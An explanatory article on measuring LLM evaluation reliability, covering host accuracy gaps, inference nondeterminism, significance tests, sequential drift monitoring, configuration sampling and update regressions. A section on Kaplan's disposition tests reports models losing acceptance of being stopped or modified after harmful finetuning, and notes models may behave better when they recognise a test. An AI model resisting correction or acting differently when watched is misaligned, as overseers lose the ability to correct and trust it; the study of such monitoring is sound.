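Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the combined effect in its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August. It ran the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, and used the results as a reference. It gave each host the same three tests, on tool use, hard science questions and recall from long documents, with 3 or 10 repeats of each. A host's index is the average of its three scores, each as a percentage of the reference score.

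The reference version of gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on the tool-use test, while the versions run by some hosts scored 22%. Artificial Analysis attributes such gaps to differences in how hosts read and format tool calls. Another open model, GLM-5.2, scored half its reference result or less on the science questions when run by the hosts with the strictest output limits. On most hosts, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched its reference result to within the margin of error, so hosts can avoid large losses.

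A host that scores 22% instead of 37% on tool use, but matches the reference on the other two tests, still has an index of 86%. That might be acceptable for a chatbot that answers questions, but an agent that looks up card payments would fail much more often.

The index also doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because hosts differ in several ways at once. For GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, though, the lowest-scoring hosts produced about half as much text as the reference, which suggests output limits or reduced reasoning. Shorter answers are also faster and cheaper, so a developer who compares hosts only on speed and cost per task may choose one that cuts the model's output short.

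## How can a real change be told from random variation?

If a bank's help desk scores 85% one month and 82% the next, it may have got worse or it may not have changed. To find out, the bank needs to know how much two scores from an unchanged system usually differ.

### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

Much of the variation comes from randomness in how the model chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable word, so in theory its answers to the same prompt should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* tested this in September 2025 by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open Qwen3 model at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight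 as "New York City".

The cause was the number of requests the server handled at once. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may order the additions differently depending on the batch's size. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. As with weights stored at lower precision, this tiny difference occasionally changes the answer.

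Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but in a speed test the server took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing this method more than halved the speed of a batch of eleven. The slowdown may be why few providers use the method for ordinary customers.

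Rounding can have a large effect on models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 7 to 13 points, depending on the batch size. The standard deviation was below 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gives shorter answers.

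Agents also vary because their tools can return different results. A web search may find a new page, or a command may time out on a busy computer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

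Small differences early in a task can determine how it ends. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. In one run it then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the other it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole folder and solved the task.

### Two models under exact repeats

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, January 2026) measures how much the wording of answers varies. It compares GPT-4o mini, accessed through OpenAI's API, with Llama 3.1 8B, run on a local machine. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times, both unchanged and with small alterations such as synonyms. The table gives the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, and the average word overlap between two answers (the words they share as a fraction of all the words in either).

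| Model | Temperature | Distinct answers, exact repeats | Distinct answers, altered prompts | Word overlap, exact repeats | Word overlap, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o mini's score of 0.24 is the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, so it corresponds to about five different texts in 20 runs. Nicholson takes it to mean that the model gives a different answer about a quarter of the time, but if those texts were equally common, two runs would differ 80% of the time. A model that never varied would score 0.05, or one distinct answer in 20 runs. The comparison also doesn't show that Llama is the more stable model, because Llama ran on a dedicated machine while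 GPT-4o mini ran on servers shared with other customers.

Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, as Nicholson acknowledges. A harmless paraphrase lowers it a lot, while adding "not" hardly changes it. A deployer usually cares more about how often the answers pass.

### How far a score can move by chance

Suppose the bank picks 150 past requests at random and the help desk passes 85% of them. The standard error measures how much such a score typically varies with the choice of requests. If p is the pass rate and n the number of questions,

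SE = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.85 × 0.15 / 150] ≈ 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error beside every score. The true pass rate probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, which here means between 79% and 91%.

A month later the bank tests another 150 requests, and 82% pass. The second score has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2.9² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.3 points. The 3-point fall is smaller than that, and an unchanged help desk would show a fall at least this large about one time in four.

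To plan a better test, the bank chooses two error rates. It might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, which is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size δ. The number of questions it needs for each version is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ² = 7.84 × 0.255 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the two error rates. (Allowing for the slightly larger variance at 82% raises the answer to 2,400.) Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

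### Counting the questions whose result changed

The bank can learn more from the same number of questions by giving both versions the same ones. Questions that both versions pass, or both fail, don't show which is better. If the versions are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947.

Suppose ten results changed between two versions, eight for the worse and two for the better. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the versions are equally good, in which case each change is like a coin toss. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. Heads comes up at least eight times in 56 of them, and tails does in another 56, so p = 112 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11. If nine results got worse and one got better, p = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 0.02. Testers usually treat a p-value below 0.05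 as evidence of a change, so the result on a single question can determine whether they conclude that the versions differ.

On 150 questions, nine losses and one gain lower the score by 5.3 points. If the bank had compared only the two averages, as though they came from different questions, p would have been about 0.22. The total number of changed results also matters. With 29 losses and 21 gains, the score falls by the same 5.3 points, but p is 0.32.

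Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test at Amazon on lower-precision versions of models. They tested only for losses, which halves the p-values above. They gave 25,282 questions to two such versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and about 9% of each version's results differed from the original model's. One version's gains and losses balanced, so its score stayed the same, while the other's score fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002. A rule that flagged any version with more than 5% of results changed would have flagged both.

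### Repeated runs and related questions

Running each question several times also reduces the noise, but only part of it. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (D + R / K) / n

For a fixed number of questions, the variance of the average score is proportional to D + R / K, where D is the variation in difficulty between questions, R is the average random variation in the answers to one question, and K is the number of runs per question. More runs shrink only R / K. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Giving two versions the same questions removes much of D from the comparison, so it works well with repeated runs, which reduce R / K.

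If the bank cares only about one fixed set of questions, such as its 50 most critical requests, only the randomness of the answers matters, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. Bjarnason and colleagues consider only this randomness when they estimate how many runs an agent test needs. With typical variation on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

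Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise unless the deployed system also runs at zero, because it changes the behaviour under test. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied as much from run to run at zero as at the recommended temperature.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by leaving out questions whose result never changes. They ran Llama ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result was the same every time. The remaining questions accounted for 86% and 89% of the results that changed in tests of two lower-precision versions. The shorter test is useful for a quick check, but it leaves out every question that the current version always passes, so it will miss a regression on any of them.

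Related questions call for another correction. If six paraphrases of a question always pass or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. The sum is positive when the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, and the clustered formula gave 1.34. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so ten runs of 150 questions are not equivalent to 1,500 different questions.

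### Many slices and daily checks

An average can hide a regression in one type of request, so a careful tester also checks each type separately. But every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Holm's correction keeps that chance at 5% for the whole set. The tester sorts the 20 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies either method to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer not to report.

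Large regressions easily remain significant after such corrections. When the bank's shorter prompt cut the passes on disputed payments from 45 to 5, the p-value was far below one in a billion. Small regressions often lose their significance. Kübler and colleagues count a 0.29-point drop in a larger Llama model as significant, but its smallest p-value was 0.025 and it was one of 17 comparisons, so it would fail Holm's test.

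Checking every day creates the same problem, because an ordinary test has a new chance of a false alarm each time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated the common practice of repeating a standard test on the most recent results whenever a new result arrives. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the help desk's normal pass rate is 90%. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the help desk has got worse. After each pass it multiplies the stake by 0.9, and after each failure by 1.9. If the pass rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is

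0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1

so the bet is fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a series of fair bets, a stake of 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The bank can therefore look after every single answer, raise the alarm at 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the pass rate drops to 80%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 70 answers. Practical versions adjust the size of each bet to the results so far, so that the stake doesn't dwindle to almost nothing while all is well.

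The 5% limit depends on an accurate estimate of the normal pass rate. If the bank measured 90% on a lucky sample but the true rate was always 88%, the bets favour an alarm from the start. Li allows some margin for this error when monitoring a product.

An alarm also doesn't identify what changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the cause may lie in users' prompts, the model, its document search, its tools, its refusal policy or the AI judge that marks the answers. To detect a change in the judge, Li has it regularly re-mark some of 200 stored answers that people have already rated. Changes to the product can't affect stored answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ratings means the judge has changed.

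Li tested the betting method by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gives slightly higher scores. The method detected the switch in all 60 simulated streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. Detection took around 500 new items, so a small change can go undetected for a while.

### Comparing a system with itself

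All these formulas rest on assumptions about the noise, and the simplest way to check those assumptions is to compare a system with itself. Any difference between two runs of one configuration must come from chance or from a fault in the test. When Kübler and colleagues reran the original Llama model with the same command, 1.3% of the results changed. With different hardware or software settings, up to 2.8% did. On the bank's 150 questions, that would be two to four changed results before anyone had edited anything. A monitor that raises an alarm over two changed results would give too many false alarms to be useful, so the bank should run this comparison before switching the monitor on.

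In October 2026, Kaplan built a procedure around such comparisons to detect changes in a model's dispositions, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. One set of 30 questions tests for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources or powers that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six paraphrases, which the analysis treats as one group. A third set contains 35 harmful requests. Another model classifies the replies.

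In the null test, each model answers every question twice, and the procedure should find no difference. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is the 5% expected by chance.

Kaplan also states the smallest change the procedure would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, it was about 3 points when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. The classifier caused at most 16% of the noise, so adding questions would help more than finding a better classifier.

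To see whether the procedure could detect a known change, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
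| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the procedure detected no change until 90% of the advice was harmful. At 75%, it could rule out a change of more than about 3 points. That result was correct with reasoning on, but the same weights behaved very differently with reasoning off. A deployer who tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money would get no warning of this difference.

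An overall score can also miss such a change. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, the combined score showed no clear change, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

The procedure also can't detect changes in dispositions that it has no questions about, or in a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it. Two AI judges rated its questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. Kaplan tested the procedure only on deliberate retraining of two small open models, so it is unclear how well it would detect a provider's update.

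Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's scores differed by up to 3 points between server instances, which a null test on a single server would not reveal. A bank that plans to compare March with June should therefore compare the system with itself across different days, times and servers. Two runs in the same hour would understate the noise.

### When a real change matters

A p-value measures the evidence that something changed, and a large enough test will detect changes too small to matter. The 0.79-point loss that Kübler and colleagues found is almost certainly real, but they note that a model that loses some accuracy can still be worth using if it is faster or cheaper.

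The opposite mistake is to treat a large p-value as proof that nothing changed. In the bank's comparison of 85% with 82%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 5, so the help desk could have become much worse without a test this small showing it.

It helps to decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. Suppose the bank can tolerate a loss of 2 points. If the interval runs from −1.2 to −0.4, the help desk has got worse, but by an acceptable amount. If it runs from −6 to −3, the bank should reject the new version. An interval from −11 to +5 is too wide to support either decision, so the test needs more questions.

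The right tolerance depends on how many people use the system and what happens to them when it fails. At a million requests a month, a loss of 0.3 percentage points means 3,000 more bad answers each month. The bank might accept that if the answers are about opening hours, but probably not if they are about stolen cards. If the new version shows one customer another customer's account details, the bank should act without waiting for a test of statistical significance.

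## How can one evaluation cover many configurations?

A bank's help desk may run in several configurations on the same day. The app and the website might use different harnesses, and a router might send some customers to a cheaper model. The bank may also want to know how the help desk would perform in configurations it could adopt later. Its evaluators have to choose which configurations to test and how to combine the scores.

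### Average, worst case or spread?

Suppose the bank is choosing between two systems. System A passes 90% of the test questions in the app and 60% on the website. System B passes 80% in the app and 78% on the website.

| What the evaluator reports | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with 90% of requests through the app | 87.0% | 79.8% | A |
| Average, with half the requests through each | 75.0% | 79.0% | B |
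| Worst case | 60% | 78% | B |
| Spread | 30 points | 2 points | B |

System A has the higher average if more than 64% of requests come through the app. An evaluator who knows the traffic should weight each configuration by its share of requests. A plain average weights every configuration equally, as if each got the same traffic. If the evaluator also publishes the separate scores, readers can apply their own weights.

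The worst case matters most when customers can't choose their configuration and a bad answer could do serious harm. But the lowest score tends to fall as the evaluator tests more configurations, partly by chance. If 20 configurations all have a true pass rate of 85%, and each gets its own 150 questions, the lowest measured score will typically be about 80%. The evaluator should retest the lowest scorer on new questions before concluding that it is worse than the others.

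Chance also inflates the best of many scores, and developers can exploit this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, discusses Llama 4, whose developer tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and published only the top score. Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 variants would add about 56 rating points through noise alone if one AI judge with one prompt decided the matches, and 32 if the results were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

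A low quantile, such as the 5% quantile that Polo and colleagues suggest for prompt templates, depends less on a single bad result than the worst case does, but with only nine configurations the two are nearly the same. Percentiles over repeated runs also need a lot of data. In an experiment on reliability, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) doubled the runs per condition from 10 to 20 to estimate them better.

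The spread measures consistency, not quality, so a system that scores 50% everywhere has a spread of zero. It is still useful beside the average because, as El Filali and Bedar point out, an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

### Nine tests instead of 81

If the bank has four choices to make and three options for each, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible configurations. The following nine tests include every pair of options.

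| Test | Model | System prompt | Reasoning effort | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current | Original | Low | None |
| 2 | Current | Short | Medium | Keyword |
| 3 | Current | Detailed | High | Semantic |
| 4 | New | Original | Medium | Semantic |
| 5 | New | Short | High | None |
| 6 | New | Detailed | Low | Keyword |
| 7 | Fallback | Original | High | Keyword |
| 8 | Fallback | Short | Low | Semantic |
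| 9 | Fallback | Detailed | Medium | None |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. Each test covers six pairs, so nine tests cover all 54. Statisticians call this design an orthogonal array of strength two. *Orthogonal Arrays* (2025) defines an array of strength t as one in which every combination of t options appears equally often in any t columns. Software testers often use a looser design, the covering array, in which each combination has to appear at least once.

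The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three options. Only test 5 uses the new model with the short prompt, and it does so at high effort. If the new model and the short prompt work badly together only at low effort, the bank won't detect the problem.

The design is also better for finding failures than for explaining them. If test 5 goes badly, the cause could be any of its four options or six pairs of options, and the bank would have to change one option at a time and retest to find out which. The nine average scores can't show whether the choices interact, because estimating the overall mean and the separate effects of four three-way choices uses all nine.

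*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes that testers report what share of the intended models they tested. The bank's nine tests would cover 100% of the models but only a ninth of the configurations, so the bank should also report which combinations it tested.

### From software bugs to language models

The evidence for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. For example, a failure that occurs in a microwave oven only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes requires two conditions. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to tell, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws.

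The share of failures triggered by one or two conditions was lower in early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, at just over 70%, and no failure needed more than six conditions. On planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, pairwise tests found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. NIST therefore warns that testing all pairs is not enough. Pairwise testing still takes far fewer tests than trying every configuration. A device with 20 inputs and ten options for each has 10²⁰ configurations, and one tool covers every pair in 180 tests.

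Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning in resumed sessions depended on the order of events.

Randomness is a further problem with language models. Ordinary software usually fails every time the triggering conditions hold, but a pair of options might make a model fail on only 10% of requests. A test that sends one request would then miss the problem 90% of the time, while a test that sends 30 would catch it 96% of the time.

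The trials on language models so far have mostly varied the input. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) reordered the answer options of MMLU questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Four options have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough to put any three options in every relative order. On four subjects, these six revealed 78% to 100% of the questions whose answer changed under any of the 23 alternative orders. However, the researchers did not compare them with six random orders. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same order, so chance explains some of the changes.

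*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) varied the style, content and errors of requests to six models to find unsafe replies. Tests that covered combinations of four features found only about as many failures as random ones. An evolutionary search, which builds new requests from those that came closest to failing, averaged 2.2 times the failure rate of the best alternative. This search is a good way to find problems, but its failure rate doesn't estimate how often real users will meet them.

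*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) applies a reduced design to the configuration itself. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, wrote input files for a physics simulator with four optional add-ons. The experimenters tested eight of the 16 possible configurations, chosen so that every on/off combination of any three add-ons appeared. Introducing the add-ons one at a time would have required fewer configurations but could not have revealed a pair that helps only when used together. On a scale from 0 to 1, semantic search over the simulator's documentation lowered the average score by 0.037, while the other add-ons changed it by at most 0.011.

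In *More Is Not Always Better*, Ming Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as tool use and planning. For a small Llama model answering questions that require several facts, the separate effects of the components explained 92% of the variation in scores between combinations. Adding terms for interactions between pairs of components made predictions for left-out combinations worse, because 32 scores were too few to estimate those terms well.

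Ming Liu's single runs also hinted at an effect that pairwise tests could miss, though much of it was probably chance. The small model scored 0.284 with tool use alone, 0.217 with structured reasoning added, 0.212 with self-evaluation added instead, and 0.271 with both added. Over ten repeats, the averages were closer together, at 0.233, 0.215, 0.193 and 0.220. The choice of model seemed to matter more. In single runs, adding self-evaluation to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised a larger Llama model's score by the same amount. A pairwise design that includes the model as a factor would test self-evaluation on both models.

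### Questions, prompts or runs?

Once the bank has scores from several configurations, it can work out what makes them vary. The score for each answer is a sum:

score = overall mean + question + version + prompt + interactions + residual

The question term is positive for easy questions and negative for hard ones. The version and prompt terms measure how much each model version or prompt raises or lowers scores in general. An interaction term measures the additional effect of a particular combination, such as when a short prompt sharply lowers scores only on questions about disputed payments. The residual is whatever remains, mainly run-to-run variation. The variance of each term is called a variance component.

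This approach comes from generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, where a pupil's mark also depends on the task and the examiner. The evaluator first runs a small pilot in which every version answers every question with every prompt, then estimates the variance components and uses them to predict how precise a larger test would be.

The pilot needs at least two runs of each combination, because with only one the evaluator can't separate run-to-run variation from the highest-order interaction (Anand, 2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*). Each repeat also has to generate a new answer. In Anand's study, the service that forwarded requests initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which made run-to-run variation look like zero.

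For the average score of one version, if we leave out the interactions,

SE² = Q / n_q + P / n_p + R / (n_q × n_p × n_r)

Here Q, P and R are the variance components for questions, prompts and runs, and n_q, n_p and n_r are the numbers of questions, prompts and runs per combination. The table gives three invented cases, each starting with 100 questions, two prompts and two runs. Doubling any one of these numbers raises the number of answers from 400 to 800. The components are in squared percentage points and the standard errors in percentage points.

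| Main source of variation | Q | P | R | SE now | SE with twice the questions | SE with twice the prompts | SE with twice the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 2 | 400 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Prompts | 200 | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Runs | 100 | 1 | 2,300 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Evaluators should add questions to the bank in the first case and prompts in the second. Repeating existing questions is never the best choice here, even when run-to-run variation dominates, because each new question also adds runs. Repeats make sense when new questions are scarce or expensive to write.

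If the bank compares two versions on the same questions and prompts, the question and prompt terms cancel out. The error then depends on how the versions interact with the questions and prompts. If the new version does badly with one prompt, asking more questions with that prompt only repeats the disadvantage, so the bank needs more prompts to average it out. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, makes the similar point that close agreement between runs shows only that the result is repeatable with that prompt and model.

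### What the components look like in practice

On MMLU, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the prompt terms for only 2.7%. But this analysis left out a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies exceeded the length limit and were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. A variance component therefore depends on which prompts the pilot included, and a pilot that includes only careful paraphrases can't measure the effect of a careless edit.

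When a model grades the answers, the choice of judge can affect the results more than the choice of questions. On the safety benchmark AILuminate, the judge and its interactions with other factors accounted for 73% of the uncertainty. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's published uncertainty intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also account for variation between tasks and harnesses don't separate any of the pairs.

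Anand measured the effect of adding questions while using a single judge. If a judge favours one system's style, it will favour that system on every new question too. The study covered 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each), and nine judges rated their answers from 0 to 5. Even with unlimited questions, one judge could not reliably detect differences smaller than 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28.

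Three of the nine judges were included to test the method, and one of those three was deliberately weak. With only the six current judges, the results were more reliable, but the limit remained. Asking the judge to choose between two answers, instead of rating each one, almost removed the limit. Pairwise comparison has its own bias, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers have to present each pair in both orders.

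The benefit of repeated runs also depends on the model. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that between 59% and 95% of the variance in single-run scores came from lasting differences between problems. Even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error by only 2.5% at the 95% end of that range, and by 23% at the 59% end.

These estimates are uncertain, especially for a component with few examples. If an evaluator estimates the standard deviation between prompts from only three prompts, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which also uses three types of prompt, calculates its reliability figures with Bayesian methods that carry this uncertainty into those figures.

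### Estimating a configuration from little data

Some configurations get only a few test questions. A hierarchical model, which treats the configurations as members of one group, combines each one's own results with those of the others. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × group average

w = T / (T + SE²)

where T is the variance of the true scores between configurations and SE is the standard error of this configuration's own score.

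Suppose the group average is 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between configurations, and a new configuration answers 14 of 20 questions correctly. Its own score is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 points. Then w, the weight on its own score, is 0.19 and the estimate is 82%. If it answered 350 of 500 questions correctly, w would be 0.86 and the estimate 72%. The estimate moves from the group average towards the configuration's own score as the number of questions grows.

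A fuller version replaces the group average with a prediction from the configuration's parts. *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) fits a model of this kind to an incomplete set of configurations of a question-answering system. The model estimates separate effects for role instructions, document retrieval and personalisation, and adjusts for each question's difficulty. In the simulator experiment, adding up the effects from the eight tests predicts a score of 0.923 for a combination that was not among them. Three runs of that combination averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.018 between runs, so the prediction was about right.

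However, the method can hide a broken configuration. If a new prompt lowers the true pass rate to 70%, the estimate after 20 questions is still 82%, because the formula assumes that the new configuration resembles the others. That assumption is wrong for a prompt that cuts replies short. Evaluators should therefore report the raw result beside the estimate and further test any configuration that scores surprisingly low.

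### Does this cost too much?

An evaluator can test many configurations without asking many more questions. If the bank has 900 stored questions, it can send a random 100 to each of the nine configurations. The average over all nine is about as precise as a test of one configuration on all 900. But each configuration's score then has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so only large failures will stand out.

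A pilot also shows when adding more prompts, judges and repeats is no longer worth the cost. On AILuminate, Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A full design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as a single run with one prompt and one judge, for only another 5% reduction. If only the prompt template varies, PromptEval is cheaper still. Staff time is harder to reduce, because someone has to set up each harness and check that it works.

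Companies can include one standard configuration in every test, as ARC Prize does with its standard harness. This addresses a second objection, that results become impossible to compare if every company tests its own nine configurations.

### A fixed exam or tests in context?

*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) argues for an exam whose task, inputs, reference answers and marking rule stay fixed, while the system under test can be a single model call, a step in a workflow or a whole agent. Public institutions rerun the exam when a new model appears, and companies rerun it after every change to their own systems.

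They focus on Latin America, where institutions buy AI built elsewhere and have little besides the vendor's claims to judge it by. For example, a model trained mainly on US case law may miss the procedural structure of an Argentine court filing. An exam written by local experts would reveal this in the deployed system, not just in the model inside it.

The proposal's weakness is that it uses the same exam to tune prompts and to audit products. Daniel and colleagues want companies to feed the exam to software that tries many prompts and keeps whichever scores highest. Part of the gain will come from luck and from fitting those particular questions, as with the 27 variants of Llama 4. An institution that then audits the product with the same questions will overrate it. Keeping some questions secret would help, but the proposal is to publish them openly. Daniel and colleagues also leave open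 how to keep the questions out of models' training data.

Cherep and colleagues object to relying on final scores at all. They describe two customer-service agents that both satisfy customers, one by asking about the problem and working out a solution, the other by immediately offering a refund. A customer-satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between them, although the second agent may encourage opportunistic complaints. A behavioural test would vary how complicated the complaint is and record how the length of the conversation changes. If the length never changes, the agent is probably following a script.

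Behavioural tests usually change an agent's surroundings and record its actions. In an earlier experiment, Cherep and colleagues altered prices, ratings and other cues on shopping websites and found that agents reacted to these cues far more strongly than people did. The researchers don't want to replace competitive benchmarks, which they consider effective when the score measures the property of interest.

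A fixed exam can contain behavioural tests. The bank could store 50 complaints, each in a simple and a complicated version, and run the agent on all of them after every change. Using the same complaints each time lets the bank compare configurations. The bank also records the agent's actions, so it will notice if the agent starts giving everyone a refund.

The two approaches conflict when evaluators discover a behaviour that the exam doesn't cover. Cherep and colleagues recommend examining deployed systems for such behaviours, which requires new tests, but a fixed exam is useful because it doesn't change. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. El Filali and Bedar distinguish checking a system for regressions, where the trend matters more than the score, from ranking systems and from measuring what the field can do. To check for regressions, the bank can keep its old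 questions as one series and start a second series for the new ones. If it has to replace the exam, it can run the old and new exams once on the same configuration to see how much of the difference in scores comes from the exam.

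## How should an update be tested before release?

Suppose the bank is considering moving its help desk to a new model version and runs 100 stored requests through both versions. The old version gets 80 right and the new one gets 84, but the case-by-case results are less reassuring than these totals.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 6 |

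The new version fixes 14 requests that used to fail and breaks 10 that used to work. The bank's staff rely on the 10 that broke, while they may have learned to expect trouble with the other 14.

### Newly broken cases

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measure this kind of damage as a share of the cases that the old version got right:

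newly broken rate = Pr[new version wrong | old version right] = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

Dividing by all 100 cases would give 10%, so a tester should state which total the rate uses.

The measure comes from work on backward-compatible models, which should still get right whatever their predecessors got right. As Sheng and Lu recount, Yan and colleagues studied the problem in computer vision in 2021, and Xie and colleagues took it up for language models the same year. Later researchers tried to prevent updates from breaking cases the old model handled correctly. In 2024, for example, Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter to make a new language model more compatible with the old one. Only people who can train the model can use such methods, so a bank that rents its model has to find the broken cases by testing.

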